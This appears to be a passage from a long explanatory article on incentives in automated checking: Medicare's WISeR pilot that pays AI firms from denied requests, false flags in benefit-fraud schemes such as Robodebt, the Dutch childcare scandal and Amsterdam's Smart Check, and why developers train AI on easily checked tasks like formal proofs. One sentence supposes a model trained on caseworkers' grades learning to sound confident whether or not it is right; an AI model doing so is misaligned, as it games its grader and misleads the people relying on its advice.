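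CMS also audits decisions. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. Doctors who make at least 10 requests and get approval for 90% of them can skip the reviews.

Some of these protections have gaps, and the appeal is the weakest because nobody can appeal a denied request directly. The doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Most patients who cannot risk having to pay for the treatment will never reach an appeal.

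CMS says a company earns only one payment per patient for a given treatment, but its detailed rules apply that limit only to requests from the same doctor within 120 days. If a patient tries again six months later or goes to a different doctor, the rules as worded could let the company earn a second payment by denying the new request too.

The exemption for reliable doctors also gives the companies a reason to be strict, because they earn nothing from an exempt doctor's patients. A doctor who makes 10 requests qualifies with nine approvals but not with eight, so one extra denial can prevent an exemption and preserve the company's chance to earn future payments.

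### What one more wrongful denial is worth

A company that wrongly denies a request and loses on appeal gives back its payment. It ends up about where it would have been if it had approved the request, minus the cost of handling the dispute. Its average gain from wrongful denials therefore depends on how often doctors get them overturned.

Suppose a clinician's review costs the company $40, each successful challenge costs it another $60, and an automatic approval costs almost nothing. If *P* is the payment and *x* is the share of wrongful denials that doctors get overturned, the average gain from one more wrongful denial is

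gain = P × (1 − x) − 40 − 60x

The table uses the $1,000 treatment above and an invented implant that costs Medicare $20,000, for which the payment is $4,850.

| Share of wrongful denials overturned | Gain on a $1,000 treatment | Gain on a $20,000 implant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $203 | $4,810 |
| 10% | $172 | $4,319 |
| 25% | $127 | $3,583 |
| 50% | $51 | $2,355 |
| 75% | −$24 | $1,128 |
| 90% | −$70 | $391 |

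The company breaks even when doctors overturn about 67% of wrongful denials of the cheap treatment, but for the implant they would need to overturn 98%. CMS's argument that the cost of repeat reviews discourages wrongful denials is therefore plausible for injections but weak for implants and surgery.

The quality multiplier does not change this much. A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses 10% of all its payments for that quarter. If extra denials raise its total before the adjustment by more than about 11%, it still earns more, because 1.11 × 0.9 is roughly 1. EFF similarly objects that poor scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

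Removal from the pilot is a much stronger threat. A company would lose the rest of a three-year agreement and probably some of its reputation with private insurers, which are bigger customers. But the threat deters wrongful denials only if the audits find them.

The real values of *x* matter a lot, and CMS has the data to calculate some of them. In a June 2026 letter, the office of Rep. DelBene, a Democratic member of Congress from Washington state, asked CMS for the number of approvals, denials and dismissals in each state and for the appeal rate (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Even those figures would not show how many wrongful denials went unchallenged.

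### Early approvals in Texas

The first figures came from Texas, where the company Cohere Health reviews requests. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first. The rate rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest.

Out of 100 requests, 62 succeeded immediately, 22 succeeded after a physician's review, and 16 failed. The physicians reversed 58% of the initial negative decisions. More than a third of patients faced an extra wait, and most of them should not have, so the first stage worked poorly whether the cause was poor software or missing paperwork.

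It also counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument. In the example above, the company could have earned $9,215 from 38 denials, but its physicians did not just endorse the first stage's results, and their reviews reduced this to $3,880 from 16 denials.

Private Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests. Comparing that rate with the Texas figures is not very informative, because CMS picked treatments for the pilot that doctors were thought to overuse, and the figures cover a short period in only one state.

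### What the lawsuit records show

EFF sued in March 2026 to get CMS's records of the pilot, and it published about 1,000 pages in September. In the first three months, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. CMS expects a decision within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

A second batch of records in October included warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters.

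| Company and state | Date of CMS's letter | Main complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |

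Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. CMS went further with Virtix, requiring it to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

Three of the four letters were about delay and missing paperwork, neither of which the payment formula rewards. The more likely cause is that the pilot launched only six months after CMS announced it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Because Innovaccer is paid only for denials, it would have earned nothing until then, which suggests that the formula matters less when the software does not work.

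Delays can still hurt people. Doctors in Ohio told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that used to be completed in about two. The hospitals had reasons to complain, since the pilot takes up staff time and reduces their revenue, but CMS confirmed the delays in its own letters.

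### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* explains that they used Epic Cosmos, a database of health records for more than 300 million people, to count the targeted treatments Original Medicare patients received each month. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. A national change that reduced these treatments, such as new medical guidance, should have lowered use in both groups.

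In the pilot states, steroid injections for back pain fell 15% and the other targeted treatments fell about 20%, compared with trends elsewhere. The researchers also checked treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, and found no significant change.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes from the study. The last column below is a rough calculation from those changes, so it differs a little from the study's own estimates.

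| Treatments | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Pilot states relative to elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

Most of the gap in injections comes from growth elsewhere that the pilot states did not share. The last row also deserves some caution. A 7% relative fall may be chance, but if it was real, something other than prior authorization could explain more than a third of the drop in the targeted treatments. (Levin-Scherz says that the counts include people outside Medicare. If so, the effect on Medicare patients would be larger than the study found, because the pilot doesn't apply to anyone else.)

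The effect shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second for injections, and from 21% to 18% for the other treatments. The university suggests that doctors learned the rules and the companies fixed early problems. Some patients who waited through the winter backlogs may also have had their injections in the spring, which would make a delay look like a saving in the first quarter and shrink the gap in the second.

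The study cannot show whether patients needed the treatments they missed, which Neprash calls the key question. Records of how many injections doctors gave do not show which patients would have benefited, and six months is too short to see whether many of them got worse, had surgery or turned to stronger drugs. The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization in general, or show whether companies paid a flat fee would have denied fewer requests, because no pilot state has such a company.

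### CMS's case and the critics' case

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* stresses that the pilot changes no coverage rules, and that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection. It also says that some doctors and suppliers abuse Medicare by billing for expensive items that patients do not need. People defend tax audits with the same argument, and it is about as strong here. If a surgeon plans to implant a stimulator that cannot help, stopping the operation protects both the patient and public money.

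The claim that nothing has changed is weaker, because although the rules on paper are the same, companies now check every claim for the listed treatments. The Government Accountability Office has reported that staff manually reviewed fewer than 1% of Medicare claims, so doctors could often get paid without proving that each patient met the rules. A patient whose doctor keeps poor notes is now more likely to go without treatment.

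CMS has better evidence from earlier trials. After Medicare began requiring prior authorization for several outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, its spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. When Medicare tested prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance rides, emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise. These results support prior authorization, but the contractors that do Medicare's ordinary reviews are paid for the cost of reviewing, whatever they decide, which suggests that Medicare could get much of the saving without giving reviewers a share of it.

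Critics focus on the incentive. Miranda Yaver argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that the pilot creates administrative barriers and delays critical care. EFF adds that AI recommendations often influence the human reviewers who are supposed to check them. The calculation above supports the critics on the incentive, particularly for expensive treatments, but it is much less certain that the incentive has caused many denials. All six companies work under the same formula, yet Virtix denied more than half of its requests in the first three months and the Texas company ended up denying about 16%. The states have different mixes of patients and treatments, and the two figures may not count resubmissions in the same way, but a gap that large suggests something besides the payment terms affects denials.

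AI may also do less in the pilot than either side assumes. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that the software performs much like the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades. The engineer also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with CMS's published rules and is a reason for some caution about the account. But if the engineer is right about the software, the pilot has so far been more a test of how to pay for paperwork checks than of modern AI.

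Better evidence would come from independent doctors reviewing a random sample of denied requests, including unchallenged ones, without knowing the company's decision. CMS's audits could provide this evidence if the agency published the results. If wrongful denials were concentrated among expensive treatments, where the formula pays most, the critics' explanation would look much stronger.

### An earlier scheme: recovery auditors

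Medicare has paid reviewers from savings before. Its recovery auditors are private firms that look for wrong payments Medicare has already made. The program began as a trial in 2005 and later went nationwide. The firms receive a percentage of each wrong payment they find, and must return the fee if the hospital wins its appeal.

Hospitals appealed so often that cases waited years for a hearing. In 2014, CMS offered to settle a large group of disputes over short hospital stays by paying 68% of the claims' value. It later made the firms wait for their fees until a case had passed the second level of appeal. Requiring firms to return their fee after a lost appeal did not prevent a very large number of disputes. WISeR uses the same requirement as one of its main safeguards.

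Recovery auditors have a more balanced incentive than the WISeR companies in one respect, because they also earn a fee for finding that Medicare paid a hospital too little, while a WISeR company earns nothing for finding that a patient needs treatment. When a recovery auditor makes a mistake, the patient has already had the care, and the hospital has lawyers and a financial reason to fight. When a WISeR company makes one, the patient may go without the treatment, and then there is no claim to appeal. A low number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the companies are deciding well.

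### The fight in Congress

Opponents tried to stop the pilot before it began. The House Appropriations Committee voted to cut off its funding, but the final spending law left out that provision. Opponents then turned to the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress and lets Congress overturn it with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature.

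CMS had not sent the WISeR notice to Congress because its parent department considered it guidance, not a rule. In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the notice was a rule, since it could affect whether Medicare pays claims and so substantially affected doctors and patients. The finding gave opponents a quick way to force a Senate vote on repeal, but it did not stop the pilot. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal.

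Opposition came from Republicans as well as Democrats. Olsen (2026) reports in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted in June to end the pilot. The committee's bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap funding law that let the pilot continue.

The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* on 8 December that Congress was trying to pass a $20 billion health package that week as part of a larger funding bill. If that bill leaves the pilot alone, Democrats can try again when they take control of both chambers in January. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the pilot. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Meanwhile, CMS can add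 companies, states and treatments under its existing rules.

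## Who gains, and who bears the errors

Under Medicare's pilot, a mistaken refusal counts as a saving until somebody overturns it. An agency that uses software to look for benefit overpayments can likewise count mistaken debts as savings. If only a few claims are wrong, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate tool will have done nothing wrong. They may only have to deal with a phone call, or they may lose several thousand dollars, depending mostly on whether the agency has to prove they were overpaid or they have to prove they weren't.

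### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose an agency runs a tool over 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. The tool flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900 (75%) did nothing wrong. The tool is still far better than chance, since 6,500 claims picked at random would include only about 130 wrong ones. But correct claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If 10% of claims were wrong, only 36% of the flagged people would be innocent.

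A vendor could truthfully call this tool 94.7% accurate, because it classifies that share of all claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. Most flags would be right only if the tool mistakenly flagged fewer than about 1.6% of the correct claims.

### Who has to prove the error

Suppose each wrong claim overpaid someone by $1,000, and the vendor gets 20% of whatever the agency collects. The agency could have its staff investigate every flag, at $100 a case, and demand money only when they find an error. Or it could send each person a $10 letter and collect $1,000 from anyone who does not show that the flag is wrong.

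Some innocent people will fail to clear themselves because they have moved house, lost their payslips or misunderstood the letter. The 40% failure rate assumed in the table is plausible, given how many people lose IRS mail audits for similar reasons.

| | Staff must prove the error | Claimants must disprove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid by people who owed money | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Paid by people who owed nothing | $0 | $1,960,000 |
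| Spent on investigations or letters | $650,000 | $65,000 |
| Kept by the vendor | $320,000 | $712,000 |
| Left for the agency | $630,000 | $2,783,000 |

The agency does more than four times as well with letters, and the vendor's fee more than doubles. Staff have much less checking to do, so the agency may need fewer of them. Those who remain will take calls from angry people. The 1,600 people who were overpaid lose $1,000 each either way.

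Other taxpayers gain as long as the debts stand. If a court later orders the agency to refund the 1,960 innocent people who paid and give each of them $500 in compensation, the refunds and compensation will cost $2.94 million. The scheme then loses $157,000, though the vendor may keep its fee.

### Robodebt

Australia tried the cheaper method nationally between July 2015 and November 2019. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the numbers differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not provide enough information owed a debt, which the government could collect from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

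This was simple arithmetic with no machine learning, and it works only for people who earn the same amount all year. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 across the year as A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to owe A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$3,250. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, writes in The Conversation that steady earnings are especially unlikely among students, because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

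In 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy warned officials that averaging might not comply with the law. The next year's proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. The government expected the wider package of checks to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

The government lost A$565 million on the scheme, according to the royal commission's figures, which the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it down, and saved about A$406 million.

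Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Robodebt has no error rate in the usual sense, because the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that relied only on averaging. Some of these people had been overpaid, and for some a proper calculation gave a debt at least as large as what the government had collected.

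Compensation has taken years. The first settlement, in 2021, paid out A$112 million. According to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and three debt collection firms earned A$11.6 million from the scheme. Documents from the royal commission later supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was.

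In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment will be at most A$3,800. Most people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which can bring up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

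The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government should never have claimed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pursued parents who claimed a childcare allowance, and two rules caused much of the harm. Under the "all or nothing" rule, a parent who could not account for a small part of the cost could have to repay the whole allowance, so a missing €200 could lead to a demand for €10,000. Under the "80/20" approach, officials assumed that about 80% of a group of parents were cheating and acted against the whole group, accepting that they would also pursue honest parents. That assumption would be badly wrong in the invented example above, where 75% of the flagged people were innocent.

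*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary inquiry report, found that the tax authority's accusations against parents were mostly wrong. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

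Neither rule needs machine learning. The government also used an algorithm to build risk profiles, but the 2020 inquiry's terms of reference excluded those profiles, so the inquiry could not determine how many families first came under suspicion because of software.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that budget cuts had led agencies to write business cases that relied on recovering wrongly paid benefits, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed". It also found that the law made people responsible for the accuracy of complicated information, and that courts failed to protect them.

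By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 applications for compensation. Parents they recognised as victims had received at least €30,000 each, and €40,400 on average, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament. The government told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that it did not expect the whole operation to need more than €11.6 billion.

### Michigan and Arkansas

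Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that followed fixed rules. When a worker's records conflicted with an employer's, the system sent the worker a questionnaire and could record a finding of fraud if the worker didn't reply. The Pulitzer Center puts the number of people falsely accused at 40,000. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings that no person had checked, it concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

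Arkansas used an algorithm with fixed rules to decide how many hours of home care people got through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that thousands of people lost hours. He said the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. De Liban eventually worked it out himself and found that it was nothing like an ordinary understanding of what care people need. Because he opposed the state in court, his account is not neutral. The state cannot later provide the care that a disabled person missed, as it could refund a wrongly collected debt.

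### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model, in 2019. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

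The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace back to the 15 facts. A person still had to check every flagged application.

It then tested whether the model treated groups equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on four fairness measures.

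| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were innocent | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

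No adjustment could have made all four equal. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved an investigation. Suppose that, in each group, a model caught 80% of the applications that deserved one and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. About 30% of the flagged Dutch applications would not deserve an investigation, compared with 20% of the flagged non-Dutch ones. The 47% and 60% may be unreliable, because they come from past decisions by staff who may have been harder on some groups.

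Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The data team then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. That nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents.

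The city used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and women than men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the applications in the training data deserved an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though with so few applications, chance may have played some part.

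In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the algorithm. The city had spent roughly €535,000, and it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff, a claim the pilot contradicted.

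A 15-member council that included welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, two-thirds of the people flagged by the hypothetical tool above would be innocent.

### What the cases share, and what has changed

Some governments counted on savings before they knew whether the checks worked. Australia put its expected savings in the budget, and Dutch agencies wrote theirs into business cases. Arkansas seems to have had no such forecast, since De Liban found no estimate of the cuts. Britain's forecasts also include such savings, so it could now face similar pressure to deliver them.

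In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, people under suspicion had to prove their innocence. That requirement probably did more harm than the software's mistakes, because a mistaken flag need not become a debt if staff have to investigate it.

Only the Arkansas case clearly involved a system that nobody could explain, although people often blame such failures on unexplainable systems. Anyone could have explained Robodebt's averaging in a sentence. Government lawyers had questioned it, and tribunals repeatedly rejected it, but the scheme continued. Publishing how a system works therefore helps only if someone with the power to stop the system takes notice.

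The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended changes that would address each problem. Agencies should document the assumptions behind promised savings so the finance department can test them. They should also publish their rules, give people a clear way to seek a review, and not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. The last change matters most in the letter example because it would remove much of the quick gain from demanding money before proving the debt.

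Many newer systems leave the decision to a person, as Amsterdam's did, and check an application before any money goes out, so a mistake is more likely to cause a delay than a large debt. But an applicant cannot easily dispute a score from a model trained on thousands of other people's cases, whereas a Robodebt victim with old payslips could show that the sum was wrong. However, people can now use AI to understand a letter and reply to it. If this cut the share of innocent people who fail to clear themselves from 40% to 10%, the number of wrongful debts in the example would fall from 1,960 to 490.

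No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to show that claimants were better off after an agency automated its checks. Amsterdam's early tests are a good model for evaluating this, because they compared the software with caseworkers and counted needless investigations for each group. A fuller study would also follow claimants and record how long they waited and how many lost money they were owed.

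Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who qualify for welfare but never apply. With the error rates in the invented example, the city would write to 1,600 people who qualify and, by mistake, to 4,900 who do not. Most of those 4,900 people would lose only the time it takes to read a letter or fill in a form.

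## What AI developers aim their models at, and what they refuse

Amsterdam trained its own model, but an agency that wanted to find people who never apply for welfare could now rent one. A frontier developer would already have chosen which abilities to train and written the terms of use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore help decide what AI is used for before their customers do. In 2026, leading mathematicians criticized what developers were aiming their models at, and the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic for refusing certain uses.

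### Why checkable tasks come first

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A program can score code by running tests on it, and a contest answer by comparing it with the answer key. Formal mathematics is even better suited to automatic scoring, because software can check every step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean.

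The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. The table applies them to a software task and to a service that a benefits charity might offer.

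| Wei's condition | Fixing a bug in a program | Advising someone whose benefit has stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, the program works again | Partly, since an agency and a claimant may disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, an appeal can take months |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many experts |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, if the tests are thorough | Weakly, since good advice can still lose an appeal |
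| It is easy to rank answers from better to worse | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Only roughly |

A simple calculation shows how much a poor check costs. Suppose a model gets a task right half the time, and the checker gives the wrong verdict at random on a share *e* of the attempts. Each attempt then carries only 1 − 2e as much useful signal, so the model needs more of them:

attempts needed = attempts needed with a perfect checker ÷ (1 − 2e)²

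The prices and error rates below are invented, and the first row assumes that a certain improvement takes 10,000 attempts with a perfect checker.

| Task | Cost of one check | Wrong verdicts | Attempts needed | Total cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof, checked by software | $0.001 | 0% | 10,000 | $10 |
| Code, checked by tests | $0.01 | 5% | 12,300 | $123 |
| Advice to a claimant, graded by a caseworker | $5 | 30% | 62,500 | $312,500 |

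Most of the difference comes from the caseworker's time. Random mistakes are also the mildest kind. If caseworkers consistently prefer confident advice, for example, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog a similar argument by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asks how far a model can "practice" a task. Karpathy's conditions for practice include being able to start again and to make many attempts efficiently. A model can try to fix the same bug thousands of times, but it cannot go back and give different advice to a family that lost its home after bad advice.

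Wei's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of these were easy to check. But researchers prefer benchmarks they can grade easily, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Models also explain rules and write letters well, although these skills are harder to check than a proof. Wei's rule is more useful for predicting which abilities will improve fastest than for listing what AI will never do.

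People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work first, as Wei notes. Programmers write test cases, and contest organisers write answer keys. If somebody paid them, caseworkers could agree on the right decision for several thousand invented households, and a program could then score a model's decisions against theirs.

### Where revenue comes in

Software companies pay for help with code, and code is easy to check, so developers have reason to train that ability early. Agencies could also use their own rules to check much of a model's work in finding people who are missing out on benefits, but few would buy a tool that raises their spending. Developers therefore face the same incentive as the benefits office in the two-task model.

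This account of revenue rests mostly on inference, because outsiders see only the abilities that developers release, not the ones they decided against. Direct sales also cannot be the whole explanation, since developers have competed hard to prove famous conjectures even though few customers would pay for a proof. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI companies are racing to solve the best-known open problems in mathematics to show what their models can do. A solved problem is an unusually good advertisement because it is well known that earlier attempts failed, and software can confirm that this one succeeded.

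The advertisement may mislead customers about what else the models can do. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wei also expects this unevenness and calls it a "jagged edge".

### Six months of solved problems

The main results of 2026 came very close together.

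| Date in 2026 | Developer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | OpenAI | Resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe flowing fluids |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Published hundreds of results from most areas of mathematics at once |
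| 20 November | Anthropic | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, in its October release, published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. (Williams counts 706 results, perhaps because one problem can have several files.) Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

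A 9% success rate is fine for a developer that can run thousands of attempts and has a reliable check that makes the failures easy to discard, though it would be hopeless for a person who had to spend a year on each problem.

Such a check can confirm a proof that people can barely read, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper in ordinary language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several proof checkers on the code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000.

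Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had spent more than a decade on the same problem without AI, and his colleagues released his 900-page draft a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Other mathematicians had been reading it for months and were still working through it, but they were learning something as they read. Software could confirm the AI proof in a day, but nobody can yet explain it.

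### The Fields medallists' objection

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, argue that companies are harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They published the statement on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and more than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

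Solving a famous mathematical problem used to bring understanding, because people could rarely do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until it was fit for a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If a model produces the answer first, everyone can know that a statement is true without gaining the ideas, the textbook explanation or the trained students. Solved problems were a good measured proxy, in the sense used for benefits agencies, until people could get solutions without the understanding and training they stood for.

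Tao also worries about secrecy. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that companies are mining. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. That would hurt even people who never use AI, and the loss would not appear in any developer's own results.

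Some mathematicians disagree about what the goal is. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, who has a Fields Medal himself, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But he thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell that second group that their temperament is wrong. (Gowers says OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.)

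M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, makes a point that is more awkward for the signatories in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions this way and then blame machines for being good at producing output. He also thinks nobody should be surprised when companies pursue commercial goals.

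Doğan is right about the incentives, but they do not justify the developers' choice. If papers were already a poor measure of mathematical value, that flaw matters more when a machine produces hundreds of them in a day. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to that given for new proofs. Mathematicians could do this without any company's permission, although judging an explanation takes an expert's time.

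### The developers' side

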